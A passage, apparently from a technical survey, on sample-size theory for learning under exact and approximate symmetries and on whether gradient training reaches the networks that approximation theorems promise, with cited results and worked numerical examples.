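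Averaging over a few copies, chosen depending on the input, is a compromise between using one representative and averaging over the whole group. Dym and colleagues proved that, with equal weights, only the average over all n! orders always preserves continuity for permutations of n points in two or more dimensions, and no finite number of copies is enough for rotations of the plane. Unequal weights can preserve continuity. For permutations, one can sort the points along several directions and weight each ordering by the smallest gap between neighbouring points along its direction, so that an ordering's weight falls to zero as two points are about to swap places in it. If no two points coincide, n(d − 1) directions are enough, which is 100 for 100 points in the plane. Allowing coincident points raises the bound to n^(2(d−1)), or 10,000 in the same example. The weights add up to 1, so the transfer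 argument applies here too.

*A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) also replaces the single representative with a set of representatives. It points out that a single one can be impossible to define for some inputs, and slow to compute for graphs, whose vertices can be listed in any order.

Dym and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST digits converted to 100 points in the plane, listed in random order. An ordinary network with no built-in invariance classified 25.5% of test digits correctly, and sorting the points along the horizontal axis raised this to 85.6%. Averaging over all 100! orderings is impossible, and averaging over 25 random ones gave 22.6%. The two weighted methods reached 88.4% and 88.7% with 25 sampled orderings per test digit, but with a single ordering they fell to about 75%, well below plain sorting.

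## Unknown and approximate symmetries

All four ways of building in a symmetry require the designer to know the group and to assume that f respects it. If the group is unknown, a network can learn the symmetry along with the function, or a separate procedure can estimate it. If f respects the group only approximately, imposing the symmetry can still lower the error, but only up to a certain sample size.

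### Learning the quotient map

Every invariant function is a composition f = h ∘ g, where g is the quotient map, which gives all transformed copies of an input the same value, and h turns that value into the output. A network without the symmetry built in has to learn both parts, and the rate depends on whichever is harder to learn, as with any compositional function.

For rotations of 64-dimensional space, we can take g(x) = |x|². This map depends on all 64 inputs, but it is infinitely differentiable, so we can set s = 128. Its ratio d/s is then 1/2, the same as for a function h of one variable with s = 2. The rate is therefore n^(−4/5), as it would be if we knew the symmetry, although the constant may be much larger. This approach doesn't improve the rate for a finite group such as the 64 cyclic shifts, because the dimension stays at 64 and h generally has as many inputs as f.

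Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, consider a composition f = h∘g, where g maps 15 inputs to 3 numbers and has 8 derivatives, and h maps these 3 numbers to 20 outputs and has 2 derivatives. The ratio d/s of input dimension to number of derivatives is 15/8 = 1.875 for g and 3/2 = 1.5 for h, so g is slightly harder to learn. Without the decomposition, f is a function of 15 variables with only 2 derivatives. The table compares the exponents a in the squared error n^(−a).

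| Basis of the estimate | Exponent a | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two derivatives in 15 variables | 0.21 | 27 times |
| Composition, from d/s alone | 0.52 | 3.8 times |
| Guarantee for networks, penalty with Lipschitz constants | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
| Guarantee for networks, simpler penalty | 0.38 | 6.2 times |
| Formula that best fits the experiments | 0.50 | 4 times |

The guarantees for networks are weaker because the proof approximates each part with a shallow network, which in effect adds 3 to the part's number of inputs. The ratios become 18/8 = 2.25 for g and 6/2 = 3 for h, so h is now the harder part. The guaranteed rate is also never faster than n^(−1/2), however smooth the parts are.

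Several symmetries can also act one after another. Suppose that six maps reduce 64 inputs to 32 numbers, then 16, and so on down to one, and that each map has as many derivatives as it has outputs. The ratio of inputs to derivatives is then 2 for every map, and the rate is n^(−1/2). The whole function has only one derivative, so smoothness alone would give a rate of n^(−1/33).

### What the norm-based guarantee assumes

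Jacot and colleagues analyse accordion networks, which are chains of shallow networks joined by narrow layers. Their bound on the estimation error is of order R/√n, where n is the sample size and R doesn't depend on the hidden width of the shallow networks. R is the product of all the shallow networks' Lipschitz constants, multiplied by a sum with one term per network. Each term is the network's variation norm divided by its Lipschitz constant, times a factor that depends on its number of inputs and outputs.

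The bound by Huang and colleagues multiplies the norms of all the layers, whereas here only the Lipschitz constants are multiplied. The difference can be large, because a zigzag function with slopes of ±1 and a thousand teeth has Lipschitz constant 1 but a variation norm of order 1,000.

The guarantee requires infinitely wide networks and training that finds the global minimum of the training error plus a penalty proportional to R. Finding such a minimum is NP-hard even for shallow networks. Lipschitz constants are also hard to compute, so Jacot and colleagues prove a second guarantee for a penalty that replaces them with products of matrix norms. This second guarantee can be much worse when several components are hard.

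The experiments used ordinary weight decay instead of either penalty. Jacot and colleagues drew g and h at random with chosen numbers of derivatives and trained on 100 to 50,000 examples. They compared 12-layer networks with a kernel method and with a shallow network of 50,000 units. The deep networks' error fell faster on some targets. Their advantage over shallow networks was largest when g was smooth and h was rough, as one would expect for a symmetry with a smooth quotient map.

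The fitted slopes best matched the compositional rate, capped at n^(−1/2), but they were too noisy to show whether the cap is real. The computed bound fell at about the same rate as the test error but was about 10^7 times larger, so it can't certify the error of a particular network.

### Estimating the group

A learner can also search for the group explicitly. Christie and Aston (2024), in *Symmetry*, start from a standard local fit, which predicts f at a point from the examples in a small ball around it. For each candidate group, they average these predictions over points spread around the orbit, and they choose the group whose averaged predictor has the smallest error. The resulting squared error is of order

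n^(−2s/(2s+D−d_G)),

where d_G is the dimension of the orbits of the largest group that leaves f unchanged. This is the rate for a known symmetry, so not knowing the group costs only a constant factor. There can be infinitely many candidate groups, but the error from a slightly wrong group is small, so the search only has to come close to the right one.

Some familiar models fit this framework. If f ignores a variable, f is invariant under translations along that variable's axis. If f depends only on a few weighted sums of its variables, it is invariant under all translations that leave those sums unchanged.

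The theorem requires s to be at least half the dimension of the orbits of the full group being searched. The reason is that each ball must contain some examples. The best radius is about n^(−1/(2s+D−d_G)), so a ball contains about

n^((2s−d_G)/(2s+D−d_G))

examples, and this number shrinks as n grows unless 2s ≥ d_G.

For three inputs, rotation invariance and s = 2, the condition holds and the rate improves from n^(−4/7) to n^(−4/5). For 64 inputs and s = 2, the condition allows orbits of at most four dimensions, which improves the rate only from n^(−1/17) to n^(−1/16). The theorem would cover rotations of 64-dimensional space only if f had at least 31.5 derivatives.

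### When a symmetry holds only approximately

Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so an object's position can carry some information about what it is, and shift invariance then holds only approximately. Suppose f is the sum of an invariant part and a remainder with mean square ε². A model that enforces the symmetry can't represent the remainder, so its squared error includes ε² however much data there is. But it avoids the error from estimating the remainder, which shrinks as the sample size n grows, so enforcing the symmetry helps until that estimation error falls below ε².

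For linear least squares with n samples, D inputs and noise variance σ², Elesedy and Zaidi's exact formula gives the sample size at which averaging the weights over the group stops helping. Averaging removes an error of σ²·a/(n − D − 1), where a is the number of weight dimensions it eliminates, and adds an error of ε². With D = 64, σ² = 1 and invariance to all permutations, a is 63. If ε² = 0.01, averaging helps up to n = 65 + 6,300 = 6,365.

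The crossover comes at a much larger n if we know only that f is smooth. In the running example with 64 inputs and s = 2, invariance under the 64 cyclic shifts divides the error n^(−1/17) by 1.28. If the constants are 1 and ε² = 0.01, this reduction exceeds the error added by enforcing the symmetry until n is about 5 × 10^22. With the same constants and a million examples, enforcing the symmetry lowers the total error as long as ε² is below about 0.1.

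### All or nothing

*The Symmetry Budget* (Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a symmetry is only approximate, enforcing part of it is often not a good compromise between enforcing all of it and none. The paper considers linear maps from 12 numbers to 12 numbers. A general map has 144 weights, a map that commutes with all 12 cyclic shifts is a convolution with 12 weights, and a map required to commute only with a subgroup of k shifts has 144/k weights. The target is a convolution of size 1 plus a random disturbance of size ε, where the size of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

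Enforcing the full symmetry imposes 132 constraints on the weights. Each constraint saves an estimation error of σ²/n. A random disturbance is spread evenly over the 132 constrained directions, so each constraint costs ε²/132 on average. If one constraint is worth imposing, then all of them are. The crossover is at

n = 132·σ²/ε²,

which is 33/ε² for the noise level σ = 0.5 in their experiments.

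| Size of the disturbance, ε | Predicted crossover | Measured crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13,200 | 13,849 |
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 3,357 |
| 0.4 | 206 | 224 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 70 |

Across 60 combinations of ε and n, the best layer was always either the convolution or the unrestricted map. The gap between the predicted and observed crossover at ε = 0.8 can be explained by two things. The error of the unrestricted map is proportional to 1/(n − 13) instead of 1/n, which moves the predicted crossover to about 65, and the sample sizes tested were 14% apart. Mohammad and colleagues attribute the gap to a correction term, but that term raises the error of the convolution, which would move the crossover the other way.

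Enforcing only a subgroup of the symmetries helps when most of the disturbance respects that subgroup. In a second experiment, the disturbance consisted of a part of size 0.35 that commutes with four of the shifts and a part of size 0.08 that doesn't. A layer that enforces only those four shifts has 36 weights. Going from the convolution's 12 weights to 36 lowers the expected error once 24σ²/n is below 0.35², at about 49 examples. Going from 36 to the unrestricted map's 144 lowers it once 108σ²/n is below 0.08², at about 4,200. In the measurements, the convolution was best up to 50 examples, the four-shift layer from 80 to 2,500, and the unrestricted map from 5,000.

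Two-layer networks with a tanh activation behaved similarly. With ε = 0.4, the equivariant network had lower test error with 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) but higher error with 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011). With ε = 0.1, its error was lower at every sample size tested. The networks had the same form as the function that generated the data, and Mohammad and colleagues describe this experiment as a control, not as evidence. Their next step is to measure ε for a real image dataset and check the predicted crossover, which nobody has yet done.

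### Imposing part of a group

The disturbance in the all-or-nothing result has no preferred direction, but real violations of symmetry often depend on how far a transformation moves the input. Rotating a handwritten 6 by ten degrees leaves it a 6, but half a turn makes it a 9. The rotations by at most ten degrees don't form a group, because combining two of them can give a rotation of twenty degrees, but a model can still be required to respect them.

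Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, cover such cases. Let λ be the share of the group's transformations that the model must respect, and let k be the dimension of the group. For finite groups and enough examples, their bound on the error is the sum of two terms that depend on λ,

λ^(2/k) and 1/√(nλ),

each with its own constant. The λ^(2/k) term is the approximation error. It is small for small λ because the imposed transformations can all lie close together, so each of them hardly changes a Lipschitz target. The other term is the estimation error, which falls as the model respects more transformations.

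The sum has a single minimum. In the paper's illustration, with the constants set to 0.04 and a million examples, the best share is about 13% if k = 1. It falls like n^(−1/5), to about 5% for 100 million examples. A partial symmetry is best here because the proof assumes that small transformations do little harm, which is a structured violation in the sense of the previous experiments.

These are upper bounds, so the λ that minimizes the bound may not minimize the actual error. The approximation bound also assumes that the output is a noise-free function of the input. For continuous groups, the combined bound is uninformative when λ is close to zero. It also doesn't cover the group of all permutations, which is too large to meet the proof's condition on group size.

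### Augmentation, penalties and built-in symmetry

The main alternatives to building in a symmetry are data augmentation and a penalty for violating the symmetry. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compares all three for networks without activation functions, whose output is Wx for a product W of weight matrices. A narrow middle layer limits the rank of W, so the problem does not reduce to ordinary least squares.

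Augmentation with the whole group has the same best solution as a built-in symmetry, and a short calculation shows why. Let x̄ be the mean of all the transformed copies gx of an input x with label y. The average loss over the copies is

|Wx̄ − y|² + the average of |W(gx) − Wx̄|².

The second term penalizes variation of the output along the orbit. If we replace W by its average over the group, the first term stays the same, the second becomes zero and the rank doesn't increase, so the best W is invariant.

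A penalty reaches the same solution only in the limit as its strength grows. Duan and Montúfar also proved that augmentation and built-in symmetry have the same critical points, where the gradient is zero. The penalty adds critical points, but they are all saddles, so none of the three methods creates a bad local minimum. These results apply to the matrix W, not to the separate weight matrices that training adjusts.

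The argument fails for networks with activation functions, because the average of such a network over the group is usually not a network of the same size. For these networks, augmentation gives only approximate invariance. Adly's network trained with augmentation matched the invariant network only after averaging at test time.

Duan and Montúfar summarise three other comparisons. Moskalev and colleagues found that invariance learned from augmentation deteriorates quickly when the inputs change, while networks trained with a penalty stay nearly invariant. Botev and colleagues reported that a penalty can outperform averaging predictions. Geiping and colleagues suggest that augmentation may help more than invariance alone on small and medium-sized datasets.

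A penalty is especially useful when the symmetry is approximate, because its strength is adjustable. For the 12-by-12 maps with ε = 0.1 and n = 3,300, enforcing the whole symmetry adds an error of ε² = 0.01, and estimating the 132 extra weights instead adds 132·0.25/3,300 = 0.01. Shrinking the estimates of these weights by half adds only a quarter of each error, or 0.005 in total. The all-or-nothing result therefore applies to the choice between subgroups but not to penalties. The best strength depends on ε, so in practice one would choose it with held-out data.

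### Randomization tests

The basic tool for testing a symmetry before imposing it is the randomization test. Suppose we want to know whether points in the plane are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin. A suitable statistic T is the distance of their average from the origin, which tends to be large if one direction is more common.

1. Compute T for the data.
2. Rotate every point about the origin by its own random angle and compute T again. Do this B times.
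3. Let m be the number of rotated data sets whose T is at least as large as the original. The p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + B).

With B = 99, we reject the symmetry at the 5% level if the original T is among the five largest of the 100 values. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) proves that this test rejects a true symmetry with probability exactly 5%, for any sample size and any compact group, if ties have probability zero. If the distribution is invariant, each point is equally likely to be anywhere on its orbit, so the original data set is distributed like one more randomly rotated copy, and its T is equally likely to have any rank.

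The statistic determines which violations the test can detect. Points concentrated equally to the left and right have their average at the origin, so the T above misses this pattern. Kernel tests compare the original points with the transformed ones using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how the average similarity of points within each sample differs from the average similarity between the two samples. With a suitable kernel and enough data, it can detect any difference between two distributions. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) found that kernel tests tend to be more powerful than an alternative that needs less computation and projects the data onto lines.

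### Testing the function instead of the inputs

The test above concerns the distribution of the inputs, but the sample-size gains depend on the symmetry of f. If the input distribution is invariant, we can apply the same test to the pairs (X, Y) and transform only X. Otherwise, this test can reject even when f is invariant. For example, most photographs of cats are upright, so the test would reject rotation invariance even if rotating a photograph never changed its label.

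Chiu and Bloem-Reddy showed that the conditional distribution of Y given X is invariant if and only if, once we know the orbit of X, its position on the orbit carries no further information about Y. For rotations of the plane, Y may depend on the distance of X from the origin but, given that distance, not on its angle.

This is hard to test because no two examples are exactly the same distance from the origin. A test has to compare examples at similar distances, and a small difference in distance can look like an effect of the angle. Tests of conditional independence that must be valid for every distribution are known to perform poorly. Chiu and colleagues therefore hold part of the data fixed and randomize the rest, which narrows the set of distributions for which the test must be valid. They prove a lower bound on the power of their kernel tests, which implies that the tests detect any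 fixed violation given enough data. They apply the tests to simulated particle collisions and use them to check a digit classifier trained with augmentation.

*Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices* (Christie and Aston, 2023) tests directly whether the regression function f is invariant. One of its tests assumes that f has a known Lipschitz constant C. It repeatedly picks a random example (X, Y) and a random transformation g, and finds the example (X′, Y′) whose input is closest to gX. If f is invariant, then f(X) = f(gX), so f(X) and f(X′) differ by at most C times the distance from gX to X′. The test counts how often Y and Y′ differ by more than this bound plus a margin t. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.05 and t = 0.1. Noise alone exceeds the margin in at most 16% of pairs, so the test can reject invariance at the 5% level if 23 or more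 of 100 pairs exceed the bound plus the margin.

Their other test doesn't need C. It computes the steepest slope between any two examples, then transforms all the inputs at random, keeps the values Y, and computes the steepest slope again. If f isn't invariant, the transformations can bring inputs with very different values close together and so increase the slope. The test assumes that the random transformations don't change the distribution of distances between inputs, and Christie and Aston don't prove that it detects every violation. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy found the assumptions of both tests too restrictive for their own applications.

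### Finding the largest symmetry group

If f is invariant under two transformations, it is also invariant under every combination of them, so a few tests can determine whether f is invariant under many groups. A square has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and four reflections, and this group of symmetries has ten subgroups. Christie and Aston test six of the subgroups and deduce the results for the rest. If each test has a 5% level, the set of groups that are not rejected includes the true one with probability at least 1 − 6·0.05 = 70%.

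They also proved that if the tests detect every violation given enough data, the probability of reporting too large a group tends to zero. At fixed significance levels, the procedure can still miss a true symmetry, so the levels must fall slowly as the sample size n grows for it to find the exact group.

One of their simulations uses f(x) = exp(−|x₁|), with the eight symmetries of the square acting on x₁ and x₂. This function is invariant under sign changes of x₁ and x₂ but not under swapping them. Any further inputs affect neither f nor the symmetry. The table shows how often the procedure found exactly the right group.

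| Number of inputs | Test | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Known Lipschitz constant | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | Steepest slope | 75% | 70% |
| 4 | Known Lipschitz constant | 4.5% | 87% |
| 4 | Steepest slope | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| 10 | Known Lipschitz constant | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Steepest slope | 12.5% | 56.5% |

With ten input variables, the closest of 500 examples is typically several units away. Because f has Lipschitz constant 1, the test allows its values to differ by as much as that distance, but they lie between 0 and 1 and so can differ by at most 1. The test therefore almost never rejects a symmetry, and the procedure finds more symmetry than f has.

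### Why passing a test does not establish a symmetry

As with smoothness, data can show that a symmetry fails but not that it holds exactly, because a finite sample can miss a narrow bump that breaks the symmetry at a single point of an orbit.

A violation that even the best test misses can also be large enough that enforcing the symmetry makes predictions worse. The limit on telling smooth functions from rougher ones applies here too. In the earlier example with D = 64 and a million examples, that limit was 0.46, so a test can miss violations with a mean square of about 0.2. At this sample size, enforcing the 64 cyclic shifts improves predictions only if the mean square of the violation is below about 0.1.

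In low dimension, a symmetry violation that the test misses is often too small to harm prediction. Christie and Aston simulated a function of three variables whose axis of symmetry was tilted 0.1 radians from the nearest candidate axis. With few examples, their procedure often accepted that candidate, and the prediction error was lower than when no symmetry was used. With 200 examples, it rejected the candidate every time.

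If we can choose the inputs, as in a simulation or a laboratory experiment, we can put an upper limit on the average violation of the symmetry, though we could still miss a rare large violation. As in the test for additivity, we measure the difference f(gx) − f(x) twice and multiply the results. With noise of variance 1, 360,000 such products estimate the mean squared violation to within about 0.003 in any dimension.

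With a fixed data set, it is usually more useful to train the model with and without the symmetry and compare the errors on held-out examples than to test for exact invariance. If the two models' predictions typically differ by 0.3 and the noise variance is 1, then 10,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate the difference in squared error to within about 0.006. If the symmetry is only approximate, the result applies only to training sets of about the size used, because the unrestricted model may become more accurate than the symmetric one as the training set grows.

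## Whether training finds the networks the theorems promise

A learning guarantee for neural networks can mean that some network of a certain size closely approximates f, that the network that best fits the examples predicts well, or that training finds a network that predicts about as well. Training here means gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the examples.

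Most of the theorems so far do not cover training. The constructions by Yarotsky and Nagler and the rates for Barron functions prove that a good network exists. The sample-size bounds by Schmidt-Hieber, by Kohler and Langer, and by Nagler and Langer concern the empirical risk minimizer. Nagler's bound still holds if the training error is slightly above the minimum, but nobody has shown that gradient descent gets that close. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit network is NP-hard in the worst case.

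For least squares and kernel ridge regression, solving a system of linear equations gives the exact minimizer. The symmetry results of Elesedy and Zaidi and of Tahmasebi and Jegelka therefore apply to predictors that can be computed. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) extends this to networks by fixing the hidden layers in advance to approximate polynomials and training only the last layer. Any solution of this training problem has near-optimal error for smooth targets. But the method is essentially polynomial regression written as a network, so the result doesn't show what happens when training adjusts every layer.

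### A spike between the samples

Even a learner with unlimited computing power can fall far short of the approximation rate. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, define a class of functions by how well networks approximate them. In the simplest version, f belongs to the class if, for every P, some ReLU network with at most P nonzero weights is within P^(−α) of f everywhere. Each weight has absolute value at most 1, and the number of layers is limited. The learner sees the exact values of f at n points of its choice.

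For this class, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that if networks may have three or more layers, no method using n function values can guarantee a largest error that falls faster than n^(−1/D), however large α is. If n values were enough to determine about n weights, the error would be n^(−α). They call the difference between these two rates the theory-to-practice gap. For polynomials and smooth functions, n values are enough to achieve the corresponding rate.

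Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, give a short proof that uses a single hidden spike:

1. Draw a cube of side n^(−1/D)/2 around each of the n sample points. Together the cubes cover at most half of the input space, so a point chosen at random has at least an even chance of lying outside all of them.
2. Centre a narrow spike at such a point. It is zero at every sample.
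3. Flip a coin to decide whether the spike points up or down. The learner sees only zeros and returns the same function in both cases, so for one of them its error is at least the height of the spike.

The remaining question is how tall the spike can be. A network with P weights and 2q layers can have slopes up to about P^q, because each pair of layers can add up about P copies of a signal. A spike of height h and width 1/M has slope hM, so it takes about (hM)^(1/q) weights. Smaller networks do little better than the zero function, whose error is h, so the spike belongs to the class only if h is at most about P^(−α). Solving for h gives M^(−α/(α+q)). Since M is of order n^(1/D), the largest error is at least of order

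n^(−(1/D)·α/(α+q)).

Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that this exponent is the best possible. If the depth may grow without limit, the spike doesn't have to shrink as n grows, and no method can guarantee an error that falls as a power of n.

Suppose that D = 64, α = 10 and the networks have six layers, so q = 3. Halving the approximation error takes 7% more weights. Halving the bound that a learner can guarantee on its largest error takes about 10^25 times as many samples.

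The average error is much smaller, because the spike fills only about 1/n of the space. In the same example, Grohs and colleagues' bound implies that the mean squared error cannot fall faster than n^(−1.02), and Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that some method achieves n^(−0.91). This rate is far slower than the P^(−20) of the approximation theorem, but it hardly depends on D. Grohs and Voigtlaender stress that it may not be possible to run the method efficiently.

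These limits apply when we know only that networks approximate f well. If we also know how smooth f is, as in Stone's setting, that smoothness restricts the size of any hidden spike.

### Accuracy at every input

The rates above describe what happens as n grows. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, computed a bound for a fixed number of samples. The target is itself a ReLU network whose architecture the learner knows. With L layers of weights, width 3D and weights of size at most c, guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 everywhere takes at least

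2^D · c^(DL) · (3D)^(D(L−2))

samples. For D = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10^160, although the network has only 11,116 parameters. Such networks can have slopes above 10^12, so they can contain very tall and narrow spikes. Choosing each sample point after seeing the earlier values doesn't help. For the average error, by contrast, the empirical risk minimizer needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with D.

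Berner and colleagues also trained networks to imitate other networks with random weights, in 8,640 runs with one or three inputs. The largest error was clearly above the average. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error was 0.0004, because the target had spikes that the samples missed. The theorem is about the worst target in the class, and whether typical networks are this hard to recover remains open.

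### Targets that no efficient method can learn

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. If they do, no polynomial-time method can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples, whatever kind of predictor it uses. This is a 1986 theorem of Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which Danhofer and colleagues apply to compositional functions.

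The reason is that one can turn a one-way function into a family of functions, one for each secret key, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each output is a yes or a no. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so about 140 examples are almost certainly enough for an empirical risk minimizer to identify the right one. But trying all the keys takes about 3 × 10^38 attempts, and a much faster way of learning would contradict the assumption that the original function is one-way.

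Each of these functions is a circuit of two-input gates, so it is compositionally sparse. A small sample-size bound for compositional functions therefore does not imply that anyone can learn them in reasonable time. However, the theorem is about the hardest circuits, and practical targets need not resemble ciphers.

### Symmetric targets and gradient methods

Symmetry reduces the number of examples needed, but it doesn't necessarily make a good network feasible to find. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, studied this for methods that learn about f only through averages. Gradient descent on the squared error is roughly such a method, because if φ is the network, the gradient of (y − φ(x))²/2 with respect to a weight is (φ(x) − y) times the derivative of φ, so the labels enter only through averages of y times some function of x. The theory concerns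 how many such averages a learner needs when each is accurate only to within a tolerance τ. Estimating one average from data takes about 1/τ² examples.

For yes-or-no functions of D bits that are invariant under a group G, Kiani and colleagues proved that a learner needs at least

τ² · 2^(D−1) / |G|

averages. With D = 64 and τ = 0.01, this is about 9 × 10^14 without symmetry and still 1.4 × 10^13 for the 64 cyclic shifts. If f is invariant under all permutations of the bits, it depends only on how many of them are 1, and the lower bound is only of order √D. These figures say little about gradient descent in particular. The class of all shift-invariant functions of 64 bits is so large that any learner would have to see a sizeable share of the orbits.

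Their result on graph neural networks is more informative because the targets there are small networks. The input is a graph, and the output doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Each hard target counts the nodes with no connections, the nodes with one connection, and so on, then outputs whether the sum of a selected set of these counts is odd or even. For v nodes there are only 2^(v+2) such targets, and a graph neural network with order v² parameters can compute each one. Choosing among them takes order v examples, but the number of averages needed grows exponentially in a power of v.

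A learner that knew the form of the target could recover the selection by solving linear equations modulo 2, so the difficulty is specific to methods that use averages. Kiani and colleagues also found invariant polynomials that gradient descent cannot learn but another efficient algorithm can. The lower bounds do not strictly cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. Berner and colleagues point out that the theory lets an adversary choose the errors in the averages, whereas sampling errors are random.

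For classical regression, *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) shows how to learn with exact invariances in polynomial time, so enforcing a symmetry is not itself the obstacle. Kiani and colleagues conclude that efficient learning generally requires the target to have structure beyond symmetry.

### What a network in its kernel regime misses

In the kernel regime, we know what gradient descent finds. A very wide network learns the same function as regression with the neural tangent kernel, so it can't adapt its features to the target.

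*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) examines how many examples are needed to learn the sawtooth T_L from the squaring network, which has 2^(L−1) teeth but needs only L layers of two units. The neural tangent kernel's weight on a wave of frequency k falls like 1/k² whatever the network's depth, so the kernel can't favour the sawtooth's frequency over lower ones, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with L. For the best possible method over networks of this depth and width, the number grows only polynomially.

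Ganguli and Constantinescu say the kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples. Their proof takes a lower bound for the hardest function in a large class and applies it to the sawtooth, which may be easier. Counting the coefficients directly gives a smaller requirement that is still exponential in L. To reach frequency 2^(L−1), the kernel must estimate about 2^L coefficients, and each adds σ²/n to the error, where σ² is the noise variance, for a total of about 2^Lσ²/n. The corresponding error bound for networks with L layers of width w is about σ²L²w²/n. If the constants are 1 and w = 2, the kernel needs about 650 times as many examples as the network for L = 20 and 300,000 times as many for L = 30.

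For L of about five or more, none of the runs found the sawtooth at any depth, width, activation or optimizer tried. The squared error stayed at about 1/12, the same as always predicting 1/2. Gradient descent fails on this target even though a good network exists and the empirical risk minimizer needs few examples.

Gradient descent did succeed on a different target, the product of four of the 30 inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. With 10,000 examples, a network with one hidden layer of 512 units reached an error of 3 × 10^(−7), while the kernel's error stayed near 1, no better than always predicting 0. In theory, the kernel needs on the order of 30^4, or 810,000, examples. On smooth targets, the kernel did as well as the network or better. For low-frequency cosines and 5,000 examples, its error was about 10^(−11), compared with 10^(−7) for the network.

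### Targets that reveal themselves step by step

Most theorems on successful training assume that the simple parts of the target are visible in the output before the learner knows the rest. Staircase functions are the clearest case. With inputs of 1 or −1, an example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

When the target is the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ of 64 inputs, a learner can find x₁ by checking which single input correlates with the output. It can then check the products of x₁ with each of the other 63 inputs, and finally the products of x₁x₂ with the remaining 62, for a total of 189 checks. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single input or pair correlates with it, so the learner has to choose among 41,664 triples. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the second term adds two inputs at once, so the learner has to check 1,953 pairs after finding x₁. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by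 Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent, training one layer at a time, learns staircase functions in polynomial time on specially designed networks.

For single-index models g(a·x) with Gaussian inputs, the difficulty of training depends on the lowest degree k of a polynomial that correlates with g. This degree, called the information exponent, is 1 for g(t) = t and 3 for g(t) = t³ − 3t. A random starting direction in D dimensions has an alignment of about 1/√D with a, or 1/8 for D = 64. The gradient's pull towards a is proportional to the alignment raised to the power k − 1. Detecting this pull above the noise takes about D^(k−1) examples, which for D = 64 is 4,096 when k = 3 and 17 million when k = 5. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved this rate in 2021 for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, for k of at least 3.

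Reusing examples can remove most of this extra data requirement. In 2024 Jason Lee and colleagues proved that if g is a polynomial, training that reuses each batch needs only about D examples, up to logarithmic factors. After a second step on the same examples, the weights depend on y² as well as y, so lower bounds for methods that use only averages of y times a function of x no longer apply.

A hierarchical polynomial g(p(x)) applies a polynomial g of degree r to a polynomial p of degree k. Zihao Wang, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee showed in 2023 that for many such p on D-dimensional inputs, a three-layer network trained one layer at a time needs about D^k examples, while kernel methods need about D^(kr). With D = 64, k = 2 and r = 3, the network needs about 4,096 examples and kernel methods about 7 × 10^10. The output must correlate with p(x) itself, because otherwise the early layers receive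 no signal about p.

### Deep hierarchies

Until recently, almost all such theorems covered networks with two or three layers. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved one for deep convolutional networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. Their data come from a tree whose root is a symbol that serves as the label. A randomly chosen rule replaces this symbol with a short string of new symbols, each of which is replaced in the same way, and so on for L levels. The learner sees only the label and the final string. If each symbol becomes two and L = 6, the input has 64 symbols, like the binary tree used earlier.

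Training starts with the layer next to the input. This layer learns to predict the label directly from the first pair of symbols, which is an ordinary regularized least-squares problem. Its predictions are poor, but its output groups together pairs that come from the same hidden symbol, because those pairs give the same probabilities for the label. The next layer receives these groups in place of the hidden symbols, and the process repeats up to the root.

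The signal weakens with distance from the label. If every symbol has m possible rules, the probabilities for different hidden symbols at level l differ by only about m^(−l/2), so telling them apart takes about m^l examples. For m = 4 and L = 6, this is 4,096 examples, ignoring factors polynomial in the model's other parameters. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues, who introduced the model, conjectured that a shallow network needs about m^64 examples, or 3 × 10^38. Nobody has proved this lower bound.

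The theorem needs several conditions:

- The learner knows how many symbols each rule produces, so that the filters match the tree.
- No string can come from two different symbols.
- Different hidden symbols lead to measurably different label probabilities. Ren and colleagues prove this for rules drawn at random in a suitable way.
- Training proceeds one layer at a time with fresh examples, and each layer adjusts only the weights on a set of fixed random features.

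The theorem does not cover the usual practice of training all layers at once. Training one layer at a time can fail on other targets, because a lower layer may fit parts of the target that higher layers should fit, and later layers can't undo the error. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found such a case among compositions of quadratic functions, and proved that a highly specialized algorithm that also corrects the lower layers can learn it.

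### Examples that include the intermediate steps

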